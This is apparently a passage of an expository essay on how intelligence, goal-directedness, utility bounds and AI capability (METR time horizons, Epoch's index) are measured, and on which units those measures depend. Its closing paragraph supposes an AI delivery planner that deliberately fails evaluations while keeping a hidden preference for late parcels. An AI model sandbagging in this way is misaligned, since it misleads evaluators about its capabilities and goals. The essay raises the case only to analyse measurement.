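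*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost all of an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to judge intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects this justification. The objection is serious because a preference for simple hypotheses doesn't imply that success in simple environments matters more.

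A carefully chosen machine can at least give the scale a reference point. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that a symmetric choice of weights gives an agent that acts at random a score of 1/2. Each environment has a twin of equal weight in which a total reward of v becomes 1 − v. A random agent's actions don't respond to rewards, so its scores in the two average 1/2. Using the measure as a test also requires approximating it, because it is computable only in the limit, as Legg and Veness note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

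### Letting environments vote

One way to remove the unit of reward is to count environments instead of adding rewards. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2021) treats each environment as a vote for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it. A lead of 1 and a lead of 1,000 count equally, so we could rescale the rewards in each environment separately without changing any votes.

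The voters are environments, and there are infinitely many of them, so the method needs a rule for which sets of voters count as a majority. Alexander and Pedersen use an ultrafilter, a collection of sets that meets four conditions. The empty set is not a majority. Adding voters to a majority leaves it a majority. If a set is not a majority, the remaining voters are. The voters common to two majorities also form a majority, which prevents cycles.

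These conditions leave many comparisons between agents unsettled. If P wins in all the even-numbered environments and Q wins in all the odd-numbered ones, the ultrafilter must count one of these sets as a majority, and the agents' performance doesn't determine which. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of ultrafilter instead of the choice of reference machine.

Alexander and Pedersen also ask when comparisons between agents still hold after switching from one formal framework to another. In their simplest example, one framework allows any whole number as a reward and the other allows only even numbers. Doubling or halving the rewards converts between them without changing which of two agents is judged more intelligent. The conversion even preserves statements such as "P is at least twice as intelligent as Q", if these mean that P earns at least twice as much as Q in a majority of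 environments.

### Subtracting the complexity of the goal

Vanessa Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence asks how much of an agent's behaviour its goal leaves unexplained. Since some utility function fits any policy, merely finding one proves nothing. Kosoy therefore subtracts the complexity of the goal and of the agent's beliefs from the complexity of performing as well as it does. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some utility function U and some prior ζ (the agent's initial beliefs about its environment) such that every policy π′ that does at least as well satisfies

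K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g.

Here ζ₀ is a standard prior that favours simple environments, so the divergence measures how much special information the agent's beliefs contain.

For example, suppose the shortest program that does as well as the agent takes 10,000 bits, the utility function takes 1,000 and the beliefs take 500. The agent scores at least 8,500 bits. A contrived utility function that rewards whatever the agent does, like one of Mindermann and Armstrong's, is about as complex as the policy, so it gives a score of about 0. Kosoy's measure avoids such functions because it uses the largest gap in complexity between policy and goal instead of the simplest pair.

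Rescaling the utility function doesn't affect which policies do at least as well as the agent's. It can change K(U) slightly, since "multiply by 7" takes a few extra bits to write. But the definition lets us choose any utility function, so we can use whichever scale is shortest to describe, and the original unit doesn't affect the score. The reference machine matters less than it does for Legg and Hutter. Changing it alters goal-directed intelligence by at most a constant number of bits, because complexity is a term in the score rather than an exponent. A constant of 200 bits would barely affect a score of 8,500, but it would make a score of 50 meaningless.

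Kosoy notes that, for a fixed utility function and prior, this is essentially Yudkowsky's optimisation power applied to policies. The default is now a randomly chosen program, and the number of bits measures how unlikely such a program would be to do as well. The same default applies to every situation, so nobody has to imagine a new one each time. However, the score measures how complicated success is, not how much is gained. If a slightly higher expected utility requires a program 5,000 bits longer, the score rises by 5,000 bits.

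Program length also ignores computing time. A short program could play perfect chess by searching every line of play, though no computer could finish the search. Kosoy's second version of the measure counts time and memory as well as program length, each with its own weight. The weights set how much time or memory counts the same as one bit of program, and somebody has to choose them. This version therefore replaces the unit of utility with several others, though these are at least units of things an engineer can measure.

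### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than random guessing does.

In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse can move towards a piece of cheese or away from it. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and not getting it has a utility of −1. For each level of expected utility, they find the most random policy that achieves it. In a single decision, this is always a Boltzmann policy with some inverse temperature β. They then pick the policy that best predicts the mouse's moves. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is ln 2, and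 the average log probability of its moves is −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

Doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the prediction unchanged, so the score is still 0.19. We can infer only the product of β and the utilities from behaviour, but this ambiguity doesn't affect MEG because it fits β to the behaviour. A common shortcut in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, is to fix β at 1. For the mouse that always gets the cheese, the average log probability is then −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with doubled ones, so the mouse appears more strongly directed at the same goal. For the 80% mouse, doubling makes the policy predict too few mistakes, and the average log probability of the mouse's choices falls to −0.82,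 which is worse than guessing.

MEG also stays the same when the utility function is multiplied by a negative number, because β may be negative. A mouse that always avoids the cheese is therefore as goal-directed with respect to cheese as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because neither behaviour is likely to be accidental, and they suggest adding a minus sign for agents that do worse than random.

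The default distribution is now a uniform choice among the available actions, so the score again depends on how we count them. If we recorded three ways of moving away from the cheese, this default would assign 25% to the correct move instead of 50%, and the perfect mouse would score 1.39 nats instead of 0.69. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions. Ten choices between two actions allow up to 6.9 nats, while an agent that presses one of two buttons can't exceed 0.69, no matter how large the consequences. MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as evidence that a policy is goal-directed, and a longer record provides more of it.

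They tested the measure in a small grid world where an agent must reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. As the agent took more random actions, its score fell towards 0. Making the goal laralso lowered the optimal policy's score, because more policies could then succeed and success was weaker evidence of a goal. But the score stayed high when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent. The optimal agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true one.

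MEG depends heavily on which variables the utility function can refer to. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the utility function can refer to the agent's own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces wouldn't be informative. Kosoy's measure handles that case by penalizing complicated utility functions, while an investigator using MEG has to exclude it. Two almost identical policies can also get very different MEG scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment.

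## Which bounds on capability or complexity depend on the unit?

Researchers can also describe capability with bounds, which are limits on what any agent can achieve with a given amount of data, training or program length. A bound depends on the unit if multiplying every utility by 10 and adding 7 changes what the bound implies about the agent. A bare threshold such as "100 utils" depends on the unit, but STARC's regret bound does not, because it expresses the loss as a fraction of the range.

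### Samples and the size of the error

Suppose a developer wants to estimate a policy's average reward by running it many times. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, says how many independent runs are enough. If every reward lies within a known range, the estimate will be within ε of the true average, except with probability δ, after

n ≥ (range² / 2ε²) · ln(2/δ) runs.

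With a range of 1, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound gives 50 × ln 40 = 184.4, so 185 runs are enough. Multiplying the rewards by 10 makes the range 10 and the same error 1, so 185 runs are still enough. A developer who rescaled the rewards but kept the error at 0.1 would need 18,445 runs, because they would be requiring ten times the precision.

The formula is sensitive to rare extremes. If a crash gives a reward of −99, the range grows from 1 to 100 and the number of runs to about 1.8 million, even if crashes are very rare. At least some of this increase is justified, because a crash in one run out of 1,000 lowers the average by about 0.1, yet 185 runs would contain no crash 83% of the time.

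Choosing among many policies takes more data, but the amount grows only logarithmically with the number of policies. If the developer tries K policies on the same random scenarios, replacing ln(2/δ) with ln(2K/δ) makes all K estimates accurate at once. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits, so each extra bit of permitted program length adds 50 × ln 2, or about 35 scenarios. About 35,000 scenarios are enough to compare every policy of up to 1,000 bits. This calculation depends on utility only through the allowed error, which is a tenth of the range.

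### How far can training raise the reward?

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that limiting a language model's KL divergence from the original, or reference, model also limits how much training can raise its average reward:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · KL), with KL in nats.

The bound assumes that the reference model's rewards are sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution. For a normal distribution, σ is the standard deviation.

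The proof can start from the agent that pays 1/β units of utility per nat, whose best possible result was (ln Z)/β. We shift the rewards so that the reference model averages 0. Being sub-Gaussian then means that ln Z is at most β²σ²/2 for every β. No policy can do better than the best one, so

gain − KL/β ≤ βσ²/2, and therefore gain ≤ KL/β + βσ²/2.

This inequality holds for every positive β. The right side is smallest when β = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals σ·√(2·KL). In the earlier two-option example, with utilities of 1 and 0, σ is 0.5. The agent gained 0.38 with a divergence of 0.33 nats, and the bound at that divergence is 0.40.

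The gain and σ are both in units of reward, so multiplying the rewards by 10 multiplies both sides of the bound by 10. "Training can gain at most 1.92σ" is meaningful on its own, but to interpret a limit of 1.92 units of reward, we would also need to know σ.

The figure of 1.92 comes from best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. Mroueh shows that, under mild assumptions, the divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16 this is 1.84 nats, which gives a limit of 1.92σ. The actual gain for normally distributed rewards is 1.77σ, within 8% of that limit. A policy that reweighted answers by exp(βr) could gain the full 1.92σ at the same divergence.

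The formula can greatly overestimate the divergence when there are few possible answers. If there are only two, equally likely by default, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples we draw. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the true divergence levels off until sampling finds a rare, better answer, while the formula keeps rising. The reward bound still holds in such cases, but it becomes loose.

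*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves an exact formula for the gain of the policy that makes the best trade between reward and the KL penalty. If the penalty is 1/β per nat, the gain is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions (the Jeffreys divergence) divided by β. In the two-option example with β = 2, the two divergences are 0.33 and 0.43 nats, and half their sum is 0.38, the gain found above. The formula depends on the unit of reward through the penalty, which somebody has to state in reward per nat.

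### Heavier tails

Mroueh stresses that no better algorithm can break the square-root bound, because it depends only on the reference model's rewards. Heavier tails do allow more. If the rewards are sub-gamma, a class that includes the exponential distribution, the bound gains a second term:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · KL) + c · KL,

where c describes the tail and is also in units of reward. For an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, both σ and c are 1. The bound for best-of-16 is then 3.75, and the actual gain is 2.38, well above the 1.92 that would apply without the heavier tail.

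With still heavier tails, there may be no bound. Suppose the reference model produces outcome n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and outcome n has a reward of 2^(n/3). The standard deviation is only 0.97. Moving 0.01% of the probability to outcome 99 creates a divergence of at most 0.0001 × 99 × ln 2, or 0.007 nats, but raises the average reward by about 859,000. The square-root formula allows a gain of only about 0.11. A developer therefore can't rely on the bound after measuring only the standard deviation and the divergence, without examining the tail.

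Developers optimise a learned reward instead of the true reward, the one they care about. For best-of-n sampling, Mroueh shows that if the two rewards never differ by more than e, the gain in the true reward is at most the old bound plus a multiple of e, which is 1.56e for n = 16. This condition only makes sense if the two rewards share a unit. The rewards from a model trained on choices are in logits, so someone has to convert them before the two can be compared.

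### How long must a good policy be?

We can also ask how many bits a policy's program needs, at minimum, to achieve a given share of the available utility. A counting argument answers this for a simple task.

Suppose an agent must answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, all worth the same, whose correct answers were chosen by tossing a fair coin. A deterministic program gives one list of answers, and the probability that a given list matches at least 90% of a random answer key is at most 2⁻⁵³¹. (The exponent is 1,000 × (1 − h), where h = 0.469 is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time.) There are fewer than 2⁵²¹ programs of 520 bits or less, so the probability that any of them gets at least 90% right is below 2⁵²¹ × 2⁻⁵³¹ = 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. For 99.9% of answer keys, every deterministic program that scores at least 90% is therefore longer than 520 bits.

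| Answers right | Share of the gap between guessing and perfection | For 99.9% of keys, the program must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | 177 bits |
| 90% | 80% | 520 bits |
| 95% | 90% | 702 bits |
| 99% | 98% | 908 bits |
| 100% | 100% | 989 bits |

The bound depends on the zero of utility but not on its unit. For "90% of attainable utility", the bound is 520 bits if we count from no correct answers and 702 bits if we count from random guessing. A complexity bound of this kind therefore needs two reference points, just as the first calibration needed A and C.

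A target of "100 utils" implies no bound on a program's complexity unless the scale's unit and zero point are fixed. Suppose an agent answers 1,000 yes/no questions whose correct answers were chosen at random. If each correct answer is worth 1 util, the agent needs 100 correct answers, and a tiny program that always answers yes will almost certainly get them. If each is worth 0.1 utils, the agent needs all 1,000, which almost certainly takes a program of more than 989 bits. If each is worth 0.05 utils, no program can reach 100 utils. If we add 100 to every total, every program reaches it.

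The argument depends on several assumptions about the task:

- The answers have no pattern. If the correct answer is yes for prime numbers, a short program gets everything right. The argument covers most answer keys, not the particular ones that matter to people.
- The agent can't learn the answers on the way. A short program that sees the correct answers and then meets the same questions again can score well, so the bound concerns only what the agent brings to the task.
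- The questions count equally. If one is worth 9,000 and each of the others 1, a single correct answer secures 90% of the total, and one bit of information about the key is enough. The bound therefore depends on ratios of utility differences, which an interval scale supplies.
- Length depends on the programming language, as with every measure of Kolmogorov complexity, and the argument ignores running time.

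### A ceiling on utility

Some arguments concern the most utility that any outcome could have. Rescaling a utility function can change the height of its upper bound, but not whether it has one. If the function never exceeds 1,000, then after we multiply it by 10 and add 7, it never exceeds 10,007.

Whether an agent's utility is bounded affects its choices. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* reports an argument by the economist Robert Aumann that if utility were unbounded, then for any probability, however small, there would be a prize so good that the agent would give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it. Aumann found this unreasonable and concluded that utility should be bounded. Suppose losing the gamble has utility 0 and the long and happy life has utility 1. An agent whose utilities stop at 1,000 will refuse any gamble with less than a one-in-1,000 chance of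 the prize. Once we name two reference outcomes, the height of the bound is meaningful too, because its inverse is the smallest chance for which the agent would take the risk.

An older argument for a ceiling comes from the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and receives $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected payment, so the total is infinite, but nobody would pay very much to play. *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021) surveys Karl Menger's reply that utility must have an upper limit. If utility equals the number of dollars up to 2²⁰, about a million, and then stays level, the game's expected utility is 21. Raising the cap to 2³⁰, about a billion, increases it only to 31.

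The survey also gives Martin's objection that any particular cap is subjective and would differ greatly between people. This is a good objection to prescribing one cap for everybody, which would require a shared unit, but not to the claim that each person's own preferences are bounded.

### Does physics limit value?

In *What is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) derive a limit on value from the physical world instead of from preferences. They assume that the part of the universe we can affect is finite in space, time and information, and that the minds that value things are physical. This leaves finitely many outcomes to choose between, so the best is only finitely many steps above the worst.

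They first apply the idea to economic growth. At 2% a year, the world economy would grow by a factor of 10⁸⁶⁰ in 100,000 years. But people could reach only the Milky Way in that time, and converting all its mass into plutonium at current prices would represent an annual return of 0.075% on humanity's present wealth. If every 70 kilograms of that mass became a person who produced $1 million a year, the return would be 0.08%. These rates are the same in dollars and yen. They do depend on how much value a kilogram can have, but even implausibly high values don't raise the rate above about 0.5%. The amount of matter people can reach grows at most with the cube of time, so any steady percentage growth eventually overtakes it.

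A count of outcomes gives only an order, but decisions under uncertainty require cardinal utility. Sandberg and Manheim argue that finite numbers can represent even the preferences of people who call some things infinitely valuable. Suppose someone ranks any amount of A above any amount of B, and any amount of B above any amount of C, and the universe can hold at most M of each. We can give one C a utility of 1 and one B a utility of M + 1. The paper gives one A a utility of M² + 1, which is slightly too small. With M = 10, one A would be worth 101, but ten B and ten C together would be worth 120. Using (M + 1)², here 121, fixes the formula.

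The repaired formula works for outcomes that are certain but not for gambles. A 5% chance of one A is worth 6.05, less than the 11 for one B, but a person who ranks A above everything else would take the chance. The delivery system raised the same problem, because no single number could represent its priority for avoiding injuries. Sandberg and Manheim respond by limiting probabilities. They imagine Robert, who gives up a dollar for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of $100 billion. Even evidence favoring a win by 10⁵⁰ to 1 would leave him almost certain that he had lost. They argue that decisions should ignore a probability too small for any possible evidence to overcome. The smallest usable probability would then be roughly one over the number of quantum states of the visible universe, which they put at about e to the power 10¹²³. If the differences between usable probabilities also have a minimum, a large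 enough finite utility for A restores its priority.

The result establishes that a finite scale exists, but it doesn't establish a particular maximum for value. Sandberg and Manheim say that cardinal utility lets us call one thing twice as valuable as another. That comparison requires an agreed zero because, as they accept, a utility scale's zero and unit are arbitrary.

### Replies to the finite limit

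After Manheim announced the paper on LessWrong in *The Upper Limit of Value*, several readers proposed ways around the physical limits on value. One argued that if the universe contains infinitely many copies of us, and we should choose as if choosing for all of them, then even a choice about a sandwich has infinite consequences. The same reader suggested that we might affect the creation of new universes, or live in a simulation whose creators have unlimited resources. Manheim answered that the paper concerns only value we can influence, which excludes distant regions. He conceded that if black holes create new universes, our actions could have an infinite impact through the number of universes created.

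Another reader pointed out that the construction requires knowing M. Someone who sets the utility of survival above that of 1,000 bananas may trade their life for a million bananas. Manheim agreed, and said that this made finding a bound important. Another commenter said that quantities can be unbounded if we don't add the goods' separate values. For example, we could count each A as 1 and give a total of b units of B the utility b/(b + 1), which is always below 1.

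The most serious objection appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Manheim also posted *The Upper Limit of Value*. One reader put the chance that physics is wrong about finitude above 0.1%, and argued that 0.1% of infinity is still infinity. Manheim replied that only very specific errors would help, and that it seems difficult to stake everything on them while neglecting the vast finite value we are nearly certain exists. This reply explains why it is unattractive to let the small chance of infinite value dominate, but an agent that maximises expected utility would still do so. Aumann's kind of bound answers the objection, because if the agent's preferences are bounded, a 0.1% chance of unlimited resources adds at most 0.1% of the distance to the ceiling. That bound comes from the agent's preferences and can't be derived from the size of the universe.

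### Capability in hours of human work

Evaluators usually measure AI systems on scales that don't involve utility. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses hours of human work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at no less than 16 hours, and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with the tasks it had at the time.

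Time has a unit that anyone can check and a real zero, so it is meaningful to say that one model's time horizon is twice another's, but this doesn't imply that the model is twice as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

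Even the ranking of two models by time horizon can depend on the chosen success rate. Suppose model P has a 50% horizon of 8 hours, meaning it succeeds at half of tasks that long, and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. Its odds are then 4 to 1 at 2 hours, so its 80% horizon is 2 hours. Model Q has a 50% horizon of 6 hours, but its odds fall to a quarter with each doubling, so its 80% horizon is 3 hours. Q therefore ranks below P at a 50% success rate but above it at 80%.

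METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that time-horizon estimates became more sensitive to modelling assumptions as AI models succeeded at most of the tasks. Correcting one mistake reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. A change of unit would have multiplied every horizon by the same factor, but this correction changed the ratios between them, which the scale is supposed to preserve.

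An hour of one kind of work may also be harder for AI than an hour of another. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. A single number of hours can't express these differences, because it implies that all tasks of the same length are equally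 hard.

### An index with anchors

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. Such indexes use a statistical model in which success depends on the difference between a system's ability and a task's difficulty. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, so the zero is arbitrary. The unit is also arbitrary, for the same reason as with β and reward. Epoch therefore has to fix both by assigning scores to reference AI models.

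Epoch has given GPT-4 a score of 125.8, GPT-5 a score of 150 and, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. The step from GPT-5 to Astra is 0.70 times the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, whatever anchors Epoch uses. Percentage differences between scores do depend on the anchors. Astra's score is 11% higher than GPT-5's, but it would be 34% higher if Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, so the 11% doesn't mean that Astra is 11% more capable.

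Ratios of rates are also meaningful on such a scale. METR spent several weeks at Anthropic investigating whether progress there had accelerated. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on the benchmark index Anthropic uses, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes this as progress on the Capabilities Index at about twice the earlier rate. Changing the anchors would multiply both rates by the same factor, so the ratio would stay at 1.9. The ratio would change if a point near the top of the scale represented less progress than a point lower down, and the choice of anchors doesn't rule this out. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier rate may have been unusually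 low.

Whether progress is exponential depends on the scale. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months while a capability index rises by 15 points a year, each doubling corresponds to 5 points, and the same progress is exponential in hours and linear in points. We can test whether task length is growing exponentially because it is measured in hours, but the claim that "AI capability is growing exponentially" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies a scale of capability with a true zero.

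### What each scale permits

In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) proposes that anyone making a claim about measuring AI should declare what they are measuring, which numbers they use, how they assign the numbers, and which changes to the numbers preserve the information. Perrier also applies Stevens's scale types to AI. A leaderboard rank is on an ordinal scale, an ability score from a statistical model of test results is on an interval scale, and training time and energy use are on ratio scales. The four declarations for the two capability measures and for utility are as follows.

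| | Time horizon | Capabilities Index | Utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| What we measure | Systems' success on tasks that humans have timed | Systems' results on a set of benchmarks | One agent's preferences between lotteries |
| Numbers | Positive numbers | All real numbers | All real numbers |
| How we assign them | Task length at which fitted success is 50% | Fitted ability | Expected utility represents the preferences |
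| Permitted changes | One change of unit, such as hours to minutes | One positive affine transformation for all systems | One positive affine transformation for this agent |

The first column is a ratio scale of task length. Treating it as a ratio scale of capability would require evidence that equal ratios of length are equal steps in capability, and Fithian's results contradict that claim. The second column is an interval scale only if one dimension of ability explains the benchmark results. Perrier warns that a system may excel at some tasks and lag on others, and then no single scale can rank all systems. A developer would then have to report several numbers, or say which tasks count and how much each one counts.

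The index and a utility function measure different things, although they allow the same kind of transformation. The evaluators choose the tasks and decide what counts as success, and the data don't record the system's own preferences. Two equally skilled delivery planners could have opposite utility functions, with one preferring that parcels arrive on time and the other that they arrive late. If both follow instructions during a test, they get the same time horizon and index score. If the second planner deliberately fails, its scores fall, but its preference for late parcels may be as strong as before.
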